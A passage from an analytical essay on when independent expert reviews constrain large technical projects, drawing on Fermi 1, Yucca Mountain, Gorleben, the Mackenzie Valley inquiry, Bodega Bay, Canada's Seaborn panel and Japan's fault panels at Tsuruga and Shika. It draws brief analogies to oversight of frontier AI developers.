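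The vote is roughly what the override condition would predict. Strauss wanted to show that private companies could build power reactors, at a time when many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build them. The committee had no legal power, and the AEC regarded its letters as internal papers, so rejecting the advice must have seemed to carry little risk. Murray's disclosure increased that risk, but only after the company had spent $8 million and sent out the invitations.

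The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had rejected the advice. A week later he told his colleagues he was satisfied because the AEC had tied the project to more research on fast reactors. The company had also promised many of the tests the committee wanted, and the permit did not allow it to run the reactor. McCullough had a point, because the letter did not advise against construction. The advice improved the terms of the permit but did not delay it. If experts say only that the evidence is insufficient, the decision-maker can agree and still go ahead.

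### The unions' lawsuit

Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. An appeals court set it aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it on 12 June 1961 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. The justices held by seven votes to two that the AEC did not have to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion called the committee's report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety, though the letter itself was worded more strongly.

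The majority relied on what amounted to a series of hold points. Before the reactor could run, the company would have to file a full hazards report, the committee would have to investigate and report publicly, and the AEC would have to hold hearings and find the reactor safe. The company could then raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The company was building at its own risk, since the AEC had no authority to consider the money already spent when deciding whether to grant the operating licence.

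Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, wrote in dissent that once the company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". Construction had continued throughout the lawsuit.

Douglas's argument holds even if everyone reasons correctly about money already spent. Suppose a reactor costs 100 to build and will produce benefits worth 120. Before construction, the company and the public gain 20 by going ahead, and a modest risk might outweigh that. Once the reactor is complete, they gain 120 by switching it on. The advice against proceeding may be the same at both stages, but after construction the regulator must weigh it against a much larger gain. A rule against considering the investment can't change this, because a regulator that ignores the 100 still faces the loss of a working reactor. The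 same is true of an AI model once the developer has paid for its training.

### What the 1966 accident proves

Fermi 1 first ran in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was injured and the containment held. The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but closed it for good two years later.

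The 1966 accident showed that a fast reactor near Detroit could melt some of its fuel, which the AEC's staff had never denied. In 1956 they wrote that further studies were unlikely to "remove all possibilities of meltdown", and they relied on the containment to protect the public. The committee had asked for evidence on three main dangers: a chain reaction that sped up as the core got hotter, molten fuel collecting into a new critical mass, and an explosion that broke the containment. None of these happened in the accident, though people often cite it as proof that the committee was right.

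Brooks came closest to predicting what happened. In a separate letter, he warned that new technologies always produce surprises, some from "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that the best way to find them was to run a prototype first. Some committee members wanted that prototype at a remote site. A loose metal plate is the kind of detail Brooks meant, although a prototype with a slightly different design might not have revealed it.

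The main claim in the committee's letter was about the evidence available in June 1956, which nothing that happened ten years later could strengthen or weaken. Even if the reactor had run perfectly for 30 years, the AEC would still have issued the permit before anyone had shown that the reactor was safe. The accident doesn't prove that the AEC's decision was unreasonable either, because the permit may have been a sensible risk that turned out badly. Judging the committee by its results would require comparing many of its favourable and unfavourable reports with what happened afterwards.

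### What Congress changed in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, was furious that the AEC had kept the letter from him. He had his staff study whether such reports should be public. Harold Price, who ran reactor licensing at the AEC, objected that experts would write less candidly for publication. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would leave the expert committee if their individual positions became known. In a telephone poll, the expert committee's members agreed to let the Joint Committee see the reports it had requested, but most did not want this to become normal practice.

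Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957, and Congress adopted its main provisions that September in the Price-Anderson Act. The act made the committee permanent by law, with up to 15 members. The committee had to review every application for a power or test reactor, and its reports, previously private, became public unless they contained classified information. The AEC also had to hold a hearing on each of these applications. The AEC therefore couldn't approve a reactor until the committee had reviewed it, but the committee had no veto, and the AEC didn't have to respond to its advice.

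By November the committee was reporting under the new rules, as in *General Electric Test Reactor* (1957), a letter to Strauss about a proposed plant in California. It's hard to tell whether publicity made the members less candid. In *Elk River Nuclear Power Plant* (1958), they told Price that the information on a site in Minnesota was "too meager to serve as a basis for a judgment". This is blunter than anything in the 1956 letter, but it was an early opinion on a site, not a formal report on an application. The committee could also be encouraging, as it was about a reactor at Bodega Bay in California.

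The same act reduced what nuclear companies stood to lose in an accident. Insurers would cover about $60 million per reactor, the government another $500 million, and the companies would owe nothing beyond that. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the Joint Committee's staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Brookhaven National Laboratory had studied an imaginary reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case it considered, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage. The insurers and the government would together pay 8 per cent of that damage. Congressman Chet Holifield had asked whether the indemnity would lead companies to build reactors in riskier places. In the override condition, Congress raised C for the AEC and lowered L for the companies.

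The Brookhaven study also shows how much room officials had to disagree with their advisers. The few experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so a commissioner could cite an expert for either figure.

### Yucca Mountain

Thirty years later, in 1987, Congress created a stronger advisory body, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, to evaluate the Department of Energy's scientific work on a different nuclear problem. The department wanted to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste inside Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The president appoints the board's members from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences, and none of them may work for the department. The board can demand draft documents, so it can comment before the department makes a decision.

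On 24 January 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) sent Congress and the Secretary of Energy, Spencer Abraham, its judgement of the case for the site. It had asked ten questions about each of 11 parts of the problem, such as how water moves through the rock and how earthquakes might affect the tunnels. It had then rated the department's work as a whole on a scale of weak, moderate and strong, and called the technical basis for the department's estimates "weak to moderate at this time".

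The board had doubts about the waste containers, for example. The department expected their outer shell, two centimetres of nickel alloy, to resist corrosion for at least 10,000 years, but people had only a few decades of experience with such alloys. In the department's main design, the surface of the containers could reach 165°C, and there were essentially no relevant data on corrosion by water above about 120°C. The board thought a cooler repository might perform more predictably and wanted the department to compare the two designs before choosing one.

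The board did not judge whether Abraham should recommend the site. It had found no single factor that would automatically rule out Yucca Mountain, and it considered the decision outside its mandate. When Nevada's two senators asked how strong the technical case was, the board repeated its "weak to moderate" verdict in its *Response to Questions from Senators Harry Reid and John Ensign* (2002).

The board had told Abraham in December that its letter would come within a few weeks, but on 10 January, before it arrived, he notified Nevada that he intended to recommend the site. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office had also recommended, in November 2001, that the government postpone the decision indefinitely, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. Abraham made his formal recommendation on 14 February 2002, and President George W. Bush approved it the next day. Nevada's governor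 used his legal right to object, but Congress overruled him that July.

Publication made the decision politically harder, because opponents quoted the board's phrase in Congress. But waiting was expensive, because the government had missed its promised 1998 deadline to start taking the utilities' waste and was facing lawsuits over it. Most members of Congress represented states other than Nevada, many of which had waste they wanted to get rid of. And because the board had not advised against the site, Abraham could say he was not contradicting it.

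The project stopped later, but there is little reason to think the board's doubts caused this. The department applied for a licence in June 2008, but in 2010 the Obama administration asked to withdraw the application and Congress stopped funding the work. Senator Reid, one of the two who had questioned the board, was by then majority leader. The administration said the site was unworkable, not that it was unsafe. In 2013 a federal court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, to resume its review with the money it had left. Its staff concluded the following year that the design met the safety rules for the period after closure, but Congress never paid for the rest of the licensing process. The halt therefore doesn't show that the board's doubts were correct.

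In January 2025 the federal personnel office told nine of the board's ten members to resign or be dismissed, and by July only one remained. Whatever the reason for the removals, a government that can dismiss its advisers can avoid the political consequences of rejecting their next report.

### In defence of the override

Many of the advisers in these cases didn't want the final say. Brooks thought the safeguards committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". The waste board wrote that policy-makers would have to decide how much scientific uncertainty was acceptable. This division of labour is sensible because an expert on corrosion has no special knowledge of how much risk Nevadans should bear for the rest of the country. An official also has to consider the dangers of doing nothing.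 If the government doesn't bury the waste at Yucca Mountain, the waste stays at reactor sites, some of them near cities.

Experts without a veto may also speak more freely. If every doubt they wrote down could cancel a project worth billions, they would face heavy pressure to leave out minor doubts. A panel with a veto may become too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident it allowed but seldom for benefits it prevented. An official who can override the panel can correct this.

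But experts can soften their views even when they have no veto. Price said of his staff's arguments with the safeguards committee over conditions, "We work them out until they are satisfied and we are satisfied." This may have improved the conditions, but it also meant that outsiders might never learn what the committee first thought.

The accountability argument is stronger, but it works only if the public knows that officials have rejected expert advice. In 1956 the AEC tried to keep the committee's letter confidential and left Murray's vote out of the press release, so voters had little chance to hold anyone responsible. By October, Vance himself suggested that the AEC might publish its reasons whenever it approved a reactor against the committee's advice. A duty to answer would make publishing them compulsory. This would be a small burden on officials when their reasons were good, and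 they would still be free to decide.

A government that overrides expert advice can argue that voters can remove it if it takes a bad risk, and that it is at least supposed to weigh the interests of everyone affected. An AI developer can't use this defence. It may know more than the panel about its own model, but most of the people who would suffer from a mistake had no part in choosing its directors and can't replace them.

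## Expert findings that stop a project through politics

An official who answers to voters may refuse a project that he could legally approve. Expert advice without legal force can help to stop such a project by giving opponents better arguments and the official a respectable reason to say no. In May 1979 Ernst Albrecht, premier of the West German state of Lower Saxony, turned down a huge nuclear plant six weeks after a hearing at which 20 foreign scientists had criticised it. It is hard to tell whether their criticism was the reason.

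### The nuclear centre planned for Gorleben

West German electricity companies wanted to build a centre for spent reactor fuel at Gorleben, a village near the East German border. The centre would store the fuel, reprocess it (dissolve it to recover the plutonium and uranium), make new fuel from the plutonium, and bury the waste in a salt dome under the site. In *The Elephant in the Room*, a lecture on Gorleben's history, Tiggemann calls the planned reprocessing plant the largest in the world. The authorities had made permits for nuclear power stations depend on progress with reprocessing and disposal, so stopping the centre could also have stopped new power stations.

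In its search, the federal government had favoured three sites in Lower Saxony other than Gorleben. A state committee then looked at 140 salt domes and recommended either Gorleben or Lichtenhorst, one of the federal favourites. Albrecht's cabinet chose Gorleben, and he announced the choice in February 1977 without consulting the public. The federal government objected at first but accepted the site that summer.

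Two federal expert commissions, on reactor safety and on radiation protection, concluded in October 1977 that the centre was feasible in principle. Albrecht's government could have relied on their findings to justify the project, but it decided to hear from scientists who were sceptical of reprocessing as well.

### The Gorleben International Review

In mid-1978 the state recruited 20 foreign scientists at the suggestion of landowners near the site. The landowners also proposed the group's coordinator, Helmut Hirsch, an Austrian physicist who had organised the work of about 70 experts for his government's information campaign on nuclear power. Hirsch had supported nuclear power when he began that job but became very sceptical of it during the work. He described the group's recruitment to a parliamentary inquiry in 2011 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 39. Sitzung des 1.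 Untersuchungsausschusses*, 2011).

The scientists called themselves the Gorleben International Review. The state paid them and gave them a secretariat, according to *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (Thompson, 2003), a memo by the scientist who led their work on hazards. They divided the project among subgroups and sent written questions to the two federal commissions. Some of these questions survive in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Gorleben international review*. Their remit covered the whole centre, including whether Germany needed reprocessing at all. They submitted their report in March 1979.

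Four of them, a geologist, a geophysicist and two physicists, wrote several hundred pages on waste disposal. They thought channels cut during the ice ages might let groundwater reach the salt, or might already have done so. They expected the salt to contain other minerals that would make it less uniform, and they doubted how well the layers of earth above it would hold back any radioactivity that escaped. They also pointed out that the dome might contain raw materials that later generations could want to dig for. They recommended investigating at least four sites, with a full safety analysis of each based on its own measurements, but did not conclude that Gorleben was unsuitable.

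### Six days in Hanover

The state then had the critics debate the project's supporters in front of the people who would decide. The hearing, *Rede – Gegenrede* ("speech and reply"), took place in Hanover on 28–31 March and 2–3 April 1979, chaired by the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Five sceptical German scientists joined the 20 foreign critics. The state chose 37 "counter-critics" to face them, partly on the advice of the plant's developer and of the federal institute that had applied to build the repository. Each day had four rounds of discussion.

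Albrecht attended throughout with several of his ministers, according to *The Story of the Gorleben International Review*. There were no lawyers. Thompson later recommended the same format for disputes over the security of American nuclear sites. Independent scientists would get enough time, money and support to prepare their findings, and would then debate government and industry scientists in front of the decision-makers. The format makes it hard for a decision-maker to claim he was never told of an objection. It also lets him hear the reply, which he would not get from a critical report alone.

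The hearing did not examine the reviewers' doubts about the Gorleben site, although these were in their report. When the discussion reached waste disposal on the fourth day, Albrecht told the participants to discuss whether salt domes in general could hold the waste safely, not whether the one at Gorleben could.

Two outside events made the hearing much more tense. On its first day, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, lost its coolant and partly melted. Tiggemann writes that the news hit the hearing "like a bombshell". A protest march with tractors had already set out from Gorleben for Hanover, where around 100,000 people joined its final rally on 31 March.

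### Albrecht's answer

Albrecht gave his answer to the state parliament on 16 May, and the full speech is in Deutsches Atomforum's *Rede-Gegenrede* (1979), the printed record of the hearing. On safety he mostly sided with the project's supporters. He said that waste in a suitable salt dome would pose no risk to people then living, and that the operator could control accidents inside the reprocessing plant. About 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. The plant's routine emissions would raise that figure for people nearby to 25.01 by a United Nations method, or to 25.06 by the critics' highest estimate. Albrecht could call the added risk small even if he accepted the critics' estimate, which was six times as large.

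He agreed with the critics about storage. More than 95 per cent of the plant's radioactive material would be in its stores, and he said no accident must be able to release it. He therefore refused to license the existing design. He required the store for incoming fuel to stay cool without relying on machinery or people, and he ruled out routinely keeping highly radioactive waste as a liquid. He also wanted a way to move dangerous material underground in wartime. With these changes, he said, the centre would be no more dangerous than other industrial plants that Germans already accepted.

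But he advised the federal government to drop reprocessing. Large parts of the population were not convinced that the plant was necessary or safe, and he didn't think it should be built until they were, even though the law allowed it. He added that leading members of the Social Democrats and Free Democrats, who governed the country, opposed the plant. He said the political conditions for building it did not exist, "at least for now".

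Albrecht also argued that Germany could wait. Spent fuel could safely stay in storage for several decades, which he called a new finding of the symposium. The main economic benefit of reprocessing would come only with fast breeder reactors, and the country could not decide on those for years.

### The review's share in the decision

The review's influence is clearest in the conditions Albrecht put on the design. Thompson says that the closely packed fuel pools were among the features the state found unacceptable, and that the risk of war was a major factor in the decision. The speech supports him on the pools but less so on war, which Albrecht treated as a risk the developer could reduce by changing the design. Thompson had led the work on these hazards, so he had some reason to remember them as important. Germany later stored spent fuel dry, in thick-walled casks, and built one such store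 at Gorleben. But the developer could meet these objections by redesigning the plant, so they don't explain why Albrecht wanted to abandon it.

The finding about storage may have mattered more. If fuel can be stored safely for decades, the benefit of going ahead now (B in the override condition) is much smaller. The protests and the accident in Pennsylvania increased C, the cost of rejecting the advice. Albrecht's own estimate of the danger didn't have to change, and his speech suggests it changed little. The symposium may therefore have contributed to the halt mainly by showing that a delay would do little harm. Albrecht credited the symposium as a whole for this, not the critics in particular.

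The refusal had plenty of other causes. The march showed how many people opposed the centre, and he gave public fear as a reason in his speech. He mentioned Harrisburg only in an aside about how popular his promise to put safety first had become, but a politician has good reasons not to say that an accident abroad has changed his mind. He was also a Christian Democrat, and his opponents led the federal government, which wanted the plant. By pointing to the divisions in their parties, he could refuse the plant and make them share the blame. His party backed him as its candidate for chancellor later that month.

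Protest may also have led to the review itself, since the state commissioned it in response to public unease. The protests then influenced Albrecht both directly and through the review. If governments order critical reviews mainly of projects that are already in political trouble, many of those projects will stop even if the reviews achieve nothing.

A simple calculation shows what a historian would need to know. Let *h*₁ be the chance of a halt with the review and *h*₀ the chance without it, and assume that a critical review never makes a halt less likely. Given that the project stopped, the probability that it would have gone ahead without the review is

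(*h*₁ − *h*₀) / *h*₁.

Suppose the chance of a halt was 80 per cent with the review. The probability that the review made the difference is 25 per cent if the chance without it (*h*₀) was 60 per cent, because of the march and the accident, and 75 per cent if *h*₀ was only 20 per cent. Nobody can observe *h*₀, because Lower Saxony decided only once. The causes also can't be given shares that add up to 100 per cent. If Albrecht would have refused only with both a large protest and a safe way to wait, the plant would have gone ahead if either had been missing, so each deserves full credit for the refusal.

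Breloer and Breyer (2013), who defend the nuclear industry's waste plans, give expert criticism only a small role in their account, *Die Entsorgung ist nicht gesichert. Wie es dazu kam*. They blame politicians who owed their position to the anti-nuclear movement, those politicians' coalition partners and, in the end, conservative parties that had tired of the subject. One would expect this view in a nuclear trade journal, but Albrecht's own speech supports the claim that politics decided the matter.

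### What happened to the plant and the salt dome

The 1979 decision cancelled the plant at Gorleben but only delayed the reprocessing policy behind it. In 1982 Albrecht's government offered Dragahn, a site in the same district, for a smaller plant. The industry chose Wackersdorf in Bavaria over Dragahn in 1985 and began building there against fierce protests. It gave up in 1989, when it could have its fuel reprocessed more cheaply in France.

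Work on the salt dome went ahead. In the same speech, Albrecht recommended deep drilling at Gorleben and said that other sites should be considered only if the results were bad. Later in 1979 the federal and state governments agreed to explore Gorleben quickly. Protesters occupied a drilling site in May 1980 and declared a "Free Republic of Wendland". More than 6,500 police officers cleared the site on 4 June. In 1983 the federal government decided to explore the dome from underground and again refused to study other sites. The mine stayed in development even after a fatal accident in 1987, which *The Accident at Gorleben* (Peters and Hennen, 1988) examined. A moratorium interrupted exploration in 2000, but the site remained a candidate until 2020, when the federal waste company excluded it on geological grounds. One of these was that the layers above the salt gave weak protection, which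 the reviewers had pointed out in 1979.

Alois Ziegler, who was responsible for nuclear waste at the federal research ministry from 1979 to 1983, defended the choice of a single site before the same inquiry as Hirsch. He said that each site took enormous political effort as well as money, and that there would be time to look for another if Gorleben failed. He also thought a comparison would settle little, because politicians would have no way to use the difference between, say, an estimated risk of one in a million and one of two or three in a million. This last argument is weak, because the reviewers wanted to compare sites in case one had a serious defect, not to rank several good ones. Ziegler acknowledged that forgoing the alternatives was a political decision.

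The same reviewers criticised both the plant and the dome, and the same premier decided on both in the same speech, with the same protesters outside. He refused the plant but allowed drilling at the dome. Drilling was a much smaller step than building a factory, and he could present it as a way of finding out more. The hearing had not discussed the dome, either. But the main difference was probably that Germany could do without reprocessing for the time being but had to put its waste somewhere, and the alternative to Gorleben was a dispute in another district.

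This history is still contested. A paper for the Bundestag's commission on nuclear waste found that the choice of Gorleben had not been transparent or based on accepted criteria. The commission's members could not agree on a history of the mine for their final report, so they printed two versions side by side.

### The Mackenzie Valley pipeline

In the early 1970s oil companies wanted to carry Arctic gas south through the Mackenzie Valley in Canada's Northwest Territories. Federal officials supported the idea, according to NiCHE's *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* (2025). One consortium, Arctic Gas, also wanted to bring gas from Alaska across the northern Yukon. In March 1974 the government asked Thomas Berger, a judge, to recommend the terms on which it should allow a pipeline, but did not ask him whether one should be built.

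Berger was a single commissioner with a staff, not a panel of technical experts. At his request, the government funded Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others so that they, like the companies, could afford experts, prepare evidence and cross-examine the companies' witnesses. He also travelled to hear people where they lived. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission* counts 45 community hearings, including some in southern Canada. In Old Crow, a Yukon settlement of 250 people, 81 spoke, according to NWT Timeline's *The Berger Inquiry*, and the evidence as a whole filled 283 volumes.

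Berger (1977) sent the minister the first volume of his report in April 1977. He opposed any pipeline across the northern Yukon, where it would disturb an important caribou herd. In the Mackenzie Valley he recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could first settle Indigenous land claims. The University of Waterloo's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* quotes him as writing that after such a settlement "the pipeline might be built in ten years' time", with greater benefits and less harm.

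Berger could only advise, but the National Energy Board, a federal regulator, was considering the same applications and could reject them. In July 1977 it rejected the Arctic Gas proposal and favoured a route along the Alaska Highway through the southern Yukon instead. Later that month, Berger told the minister that his advice was consistent with the Board's report. His findings, published two months before the Board's decision, may have influenced it, or the Board may have reached a similar view from similar evidence. If the Board would have rejected Arctic Gas anyway, his report was not needed to stop that application.

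In 1976 the Supreme Court of Canada disqualified the Board's chairman from the case because he had helped to plan the Arctic Gas project as head of a state-owned investment company. The Board had to restart its hearings, which gave Berger more time to finish before the Board decided.

In *The immediate and lasting impact of the inquiry*, Abele thinks it unlikely that Berger stopped the pipeline, although many people in the North believe he did. She argues that by the end of the 1970s, changes in the world energy market had removed the need to build a large gas pipeline at once. The history of two other pipelines supports her view. The Alaska Highway gas pipeline had expert support, no opposition from Berger and the Canadian government's approval, but its economics were poor and nobody built its northern part. Companies still wanted an oil pipeline from Norman Wells to Alberta, through some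 of the same Dene land. The federal cabinet approved it three years after Berger's report, although he had recommended a ten-year delay, and it went ahead.

The inquiry probably had more effect on the terms of later projects. Several Indigenous groups settled their land claims in the 1980s and 1990s, and a national park now protects part of the northern Yukon. When companies again proposed a Mackenzie gas pipeline, an Indigenous-owned group was to own a share. The government approved that project in 2011, but the companies abandoned it in 2017 because gas prices were too low.

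### Bodega Bay and the Seaborn panel

A reactor project at Bodega Bay in California stopped although the experts with the most formal standing had approved it. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build on a headland close to the San Andreas fault. It had already dug a deep pit for the reactor when geologists found a smaller fault running through it in 1963. The utility then proposed a foundation that would let the ground shift beneath the building, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found this acceptable in October 1964. Days later, the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff concluded that the site was unsuitable, because nobody had tested such a design and a failure could be very serious.

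Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew before the end of the month, without waiting for a formal decision. Local campaigners had fought the plant for years and hired their own experts, and the Secretary of the Interior had expressed concern about earthquakes. The staff's finding had no final legal force, but to continue, the utility would have had to publicly defend building a reactor on a fault against the objections of the regulator's own engineers. Given the timing, the staff report was probably the immediate cause of the withdrawal. This is the clearest case here of a technical finding helping to stop a project, though the finding came from government employees and contradicted the independent panel.

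In Canada, a panel chaired by Blair Seaborn, a retired diplomat and civil servant, spent more than eight years reviewing a plan to bury spent nuclear fuel deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield. In 1998 it reported that the plan's technical safety had, on balance, been adequately demonstrated for this early stage, but that its safety from a social perspective had not. The panel found that the plan lacked broad public support and so was not acceptable as national policy. Albrecht, a politician, had said much the same about Gorleben, but in Canada the reviewers reached this conclusion themselves.

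An expert panel that judges public acceptance risks going beyond its expertise. The Seaborn panel could reasonably defend doing so, because its terms of reference covered acceptability as well as safety and it had held public hearings in five provinces. It also gave separate verdicts on safety and acceptability, which let readers see that better engineering alone would not solve the problem. The federal and Ontario governments had agreed in 1981 not to look for a site until the concept was accepted, so the negative verdict kept the search from starting. In 2007 the federal government adopted a more gradual plan, which still ended in deep burial. In 2024 the waste organisation chose a site in Ontario, after the nearby town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to host it. The verdict therefore delayed the project for a long time but did not end it, and the organisation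 used the delay to obtain local consent.

### Conditions the cases share

In all four cases the findings became public. At Gorleben the two sides also debated them in front of the premier, and in Canada newspapers and television followed Berger from settlement to settlement. Private advice, like the letter about the Detroit reactor, would have given opponents little to quote before the decision.

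The final decision was also still open each time. Lower Saxony had not issued a licence, Ottawa had not approved a pipeline, and Canada had not begun to look for a burial site. At Bodega Bay, the utility had dug its pit but had no permit for the reactor. Refusal therefore wasted only some planning and the excavation at Bodega Bay.

In each case, someone outside the sponsoring company had the power to refuse the project. Albrecht's state government was the licensing authority, and the Atomic Energy Commission could deny a permit. The Canadian government could reject a pipeline or a nuclear waste plan. None of these officials had to follow the advice of the experts who criticized the project, but the experts needed at least one official who had the power to refuse it and might be willing to do so.

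Organised opponents made it politically damaging to ignore the findings. Their opposition began before the experts reported, and at Gorleben they suggested who the experts should be. They also kept raising the subject after the report, which a panel cannot do if it dissolves when its work is done.

Another condition was that the country had an alternative. Germany could keep its spent fuel in storage, Canada had a second pipeline route and could leave its waste at the power stations, and Pacific Gas and Electric could generate electricity elsewhere. A panel that wants its doubts to influence the decision may therefore benefit from examining what would happen if the project were delayed. The Gorleben symposium did this for spent fuel, and Albrecht used its finding in his case against the plant.

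Some of these conditions would be hard to meet for a frontier AI project. Farmers near Gorleben knew where the plant would be and organised to protect their own land. A training run spreads its risk across people worldwide, few of whom know it is taking place. The most obvious alternative to a developer's project may also be a rival's project, so showing that the company can wait would not be enough to show that the country can.

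### How little four cases can prove

Four cases are too few to show that these conditions are necessary, let alone sufficient. The cases come from two industries and three countries, all democracies with a free press. Not all of them count as successes for independent expert review. Berger led a public inquiry, the favourable panel at Bodega Bay did not prevail, and the Seaborn panel found the technology adequate.

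The cases are not a random sample either. Historians, campaigners and former panel members write about reviews that seem to have stopped something, while a critical report that a government quietly ignored may be recorded only in an archive. If 100 projects received critical reviews and 10 of them stopped, writers might describe 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that continued. A reader would then find 17 cases and conclude that critical reviews precede a halt nearly half the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

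Projects also stop for reasons unrelated to expert review. US utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly because electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected and costs rose. To estimate how much reviews contribute to stopping projects, a researcher would have to list similar projects before knowing how they ended, record which received critical findings, and compare how many stopped with and without such findings. The researcher would also need to know how strong the opposition to each project was before its review began, because governments may have ordered reviews for the projects already in most trouble.

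## Findings that a regulator or a prior promise makes binding

The experts at Gorleben and in the Mackenzie Valley needed a politician willing to act on their findings. Two arrangements can make a panel without power of its own less dependent on such a politician. A regulator may adopt the panel's finding and apply a rule to it, as Japan's did with reactors built over earthquake faults. Or the sponsor may promise before the review to accept the result, as a group at Harvard did with a balloon experiment on cooling the planet.

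### Japan's panels on earthquake faults

After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In late 2012 it began sending panels of outside earth scientists to six nuclear sites to examine doubts about the faults under the buildings. Four learned societies recommended members, and the NRA excluded anyone who had taken part in earlier official safety reviews of the plants. This kept out people who would have had to admit their own mistakes, but probably also some who knew the sites best. According to The Japan Times' *Fault said active* (2013), the five experts who judged the Tsuruga plant included an insider, NRA commissioner Kunihiko Shimazaki, who also belonged to the body that would decide what to do about the finding.

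Each panel's main task was to find out whether a fault had moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. Japan's rules treat such a fault as active and forbid reactor buildings and other important facilities above it. Geologists usually dig a trench across the fault and look for a layer of sediment whose age they know. If an old enough layer runs across the fault unbroken, the fault has not moved since the layer formed. If erosion or construction has removed the layer, geologists must rely on less direct evidence, and competent geologists may disagree about it.

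The rule settled in advance, rather crudely, how much risk to accept, a question that the Yucca Mountain board had left to politicians. A fault that slips once every 100,000 years has about one chance in 2,500 of slipping during a reactor's 40-year life. Some engineers might accept that risk or try to design for it, as the utility at Bodega Bay did. The panels only had to date the fault's last movement and didn't have to consider whether those engineers were right.

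### Eleven years at Tsuruga 2

Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga 2 reactor, on the Sea of Japan coast, has not run since May 2011. It sits above a zone of crushed rock called D-1. The panel concluded that D-1 was a branch of a known active fault nearby and that both appeared to have moved recently enough to count as active, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan's NRA determines Tsuruga Nuclear Plant built over active fault*. In a January 2013 draft, quoted in The Japan Times' *Active fault to scuttle Tsuruga plant* (2013), the panel added that it could review this judgement "if new knowledge is obtained".

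The NRA accepted the finding on 22 May 2013. The Japan Times' *NRA backs Tsuruga active fault finding* (2013) reported that the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, saw "a need to accept the conclusion sincerely". The press largely assumed the reactor would never restart, but the NRA had accepted only a statement about geology. It had not refused permission to restart, because the company had not yet applied under the new safety standards, which came out the following month.

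Japan Atomic Power contested the finding from the start. It commissioned an international team of experts, who found the faults inactive, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga faults inactive, says study*. In July 2013 it gave the NRA new data. The panel reopened its evaluation but reached the same conclusion in a November 2014 draft. The company listed 61 alleged problems with this draft, including factual mistakes and omissions. According to the industry association JAIF, the NRA asked experts from its other fault panels for their views the next day. These experts had no earlier verdict on Tsuruga to defend, although they may have shared the first panel's assumptions.

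When the NRA accepted the second report in March 2015, it announced that it would treat the panel's evaluation as "important information" in any examination of the reactor, according to JAIF. The finding was therefore evidence, not a ruling, and the NRA would have to judge the fault again if Japan Atomic Power applied to restart the reactor. The company applied that November.

Problems with the company's records then held up the review. S&P Global (2024) reports that the company's data contained more than 1,000 errors and that the review stopped from 2020 until December 2022. The NRA had found that the company had rewritten some descriptions of its drill cores, changing "unconsolidated" material to "consolidated". This could affect the verdict, because soft material in a fault can be a sign of recent movement. The company answered that it had replaced observations made by eye with later microscope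 results. Even if the change was innocent, the reviewers needed to see both versions. The NRA gave the company until the end of August 2023 to submit corrected documents.

By then the argument had moved to another fault, K, which lies about 300 metres north of the reactor building, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan's nuclear regulator rejects Tsuruga NPP restart over seismic safety concerns*. On 26 July 2024 an NRA review team concluded that it could not rule out either that K had moved in about the last 120,000 years or that it continued as far as D-1, under the reactor. The company needed to rule out only one of these, because an active fault that stopped short of the building would not have broken the rule. It asked for more time to investigate, but the NRA opened a draft refusal to public comment for 30 days and made it final on 13 November 2024. World Nuclear News'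 *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* gives the legal ground as non-compliance with the safety standards.

The panel's finding had taken almost eleven and a half years to lead to a binding decision. The panel had called the fault active, but the NRA said only that it could not exclude this, which was enough to refuse the company's application because the operator carried the burden of proof. ABC News reported that the NRA had not ordered the company to dismantle the reactor and that the company could apply again.

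The reactor stayed off throughout the dispute because it could not restart without the NRA's approval. Every objection from the company and every error in its data therefore prolonged the shutdown. If the reactor had been allowed to run until the NRA proved the fault active, the same delays might have kept it running above the fault for eleven years.

### The finding at Shika that did not last

The panel at Shika, a two-reactor plant on the Noto peninsula, had weaker evidence. One fault, S-1, runs directly beneath Unit 1. Two others, S-2 and S-6, cross important cooling pipes for Unit 2 but do not run under its reactor building, so the owner, Hokuriku Electric Power, could perhaps have solved that problem by altering the pipes. According to JAIF, the panel's evidence included a drawing from the construction of Unit 1, which the experts took as a sign that S-1 was active.

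In a July 2015 draft, the panel wrote that it had found no clear basis for saying that the faults had moved in the relevant period, but that the possibility "cannot be denied". JAIF reported that Hokuriku Electric called this judgement "hardly rational". In March 2016 the panel went further and called it "reasonable" to interpret S-1 as active. The company again disagreed, saying its data showed the fault was inactive, according to The Japan Times' *Shika reactor sits atop geological fault that may be active* (2016).

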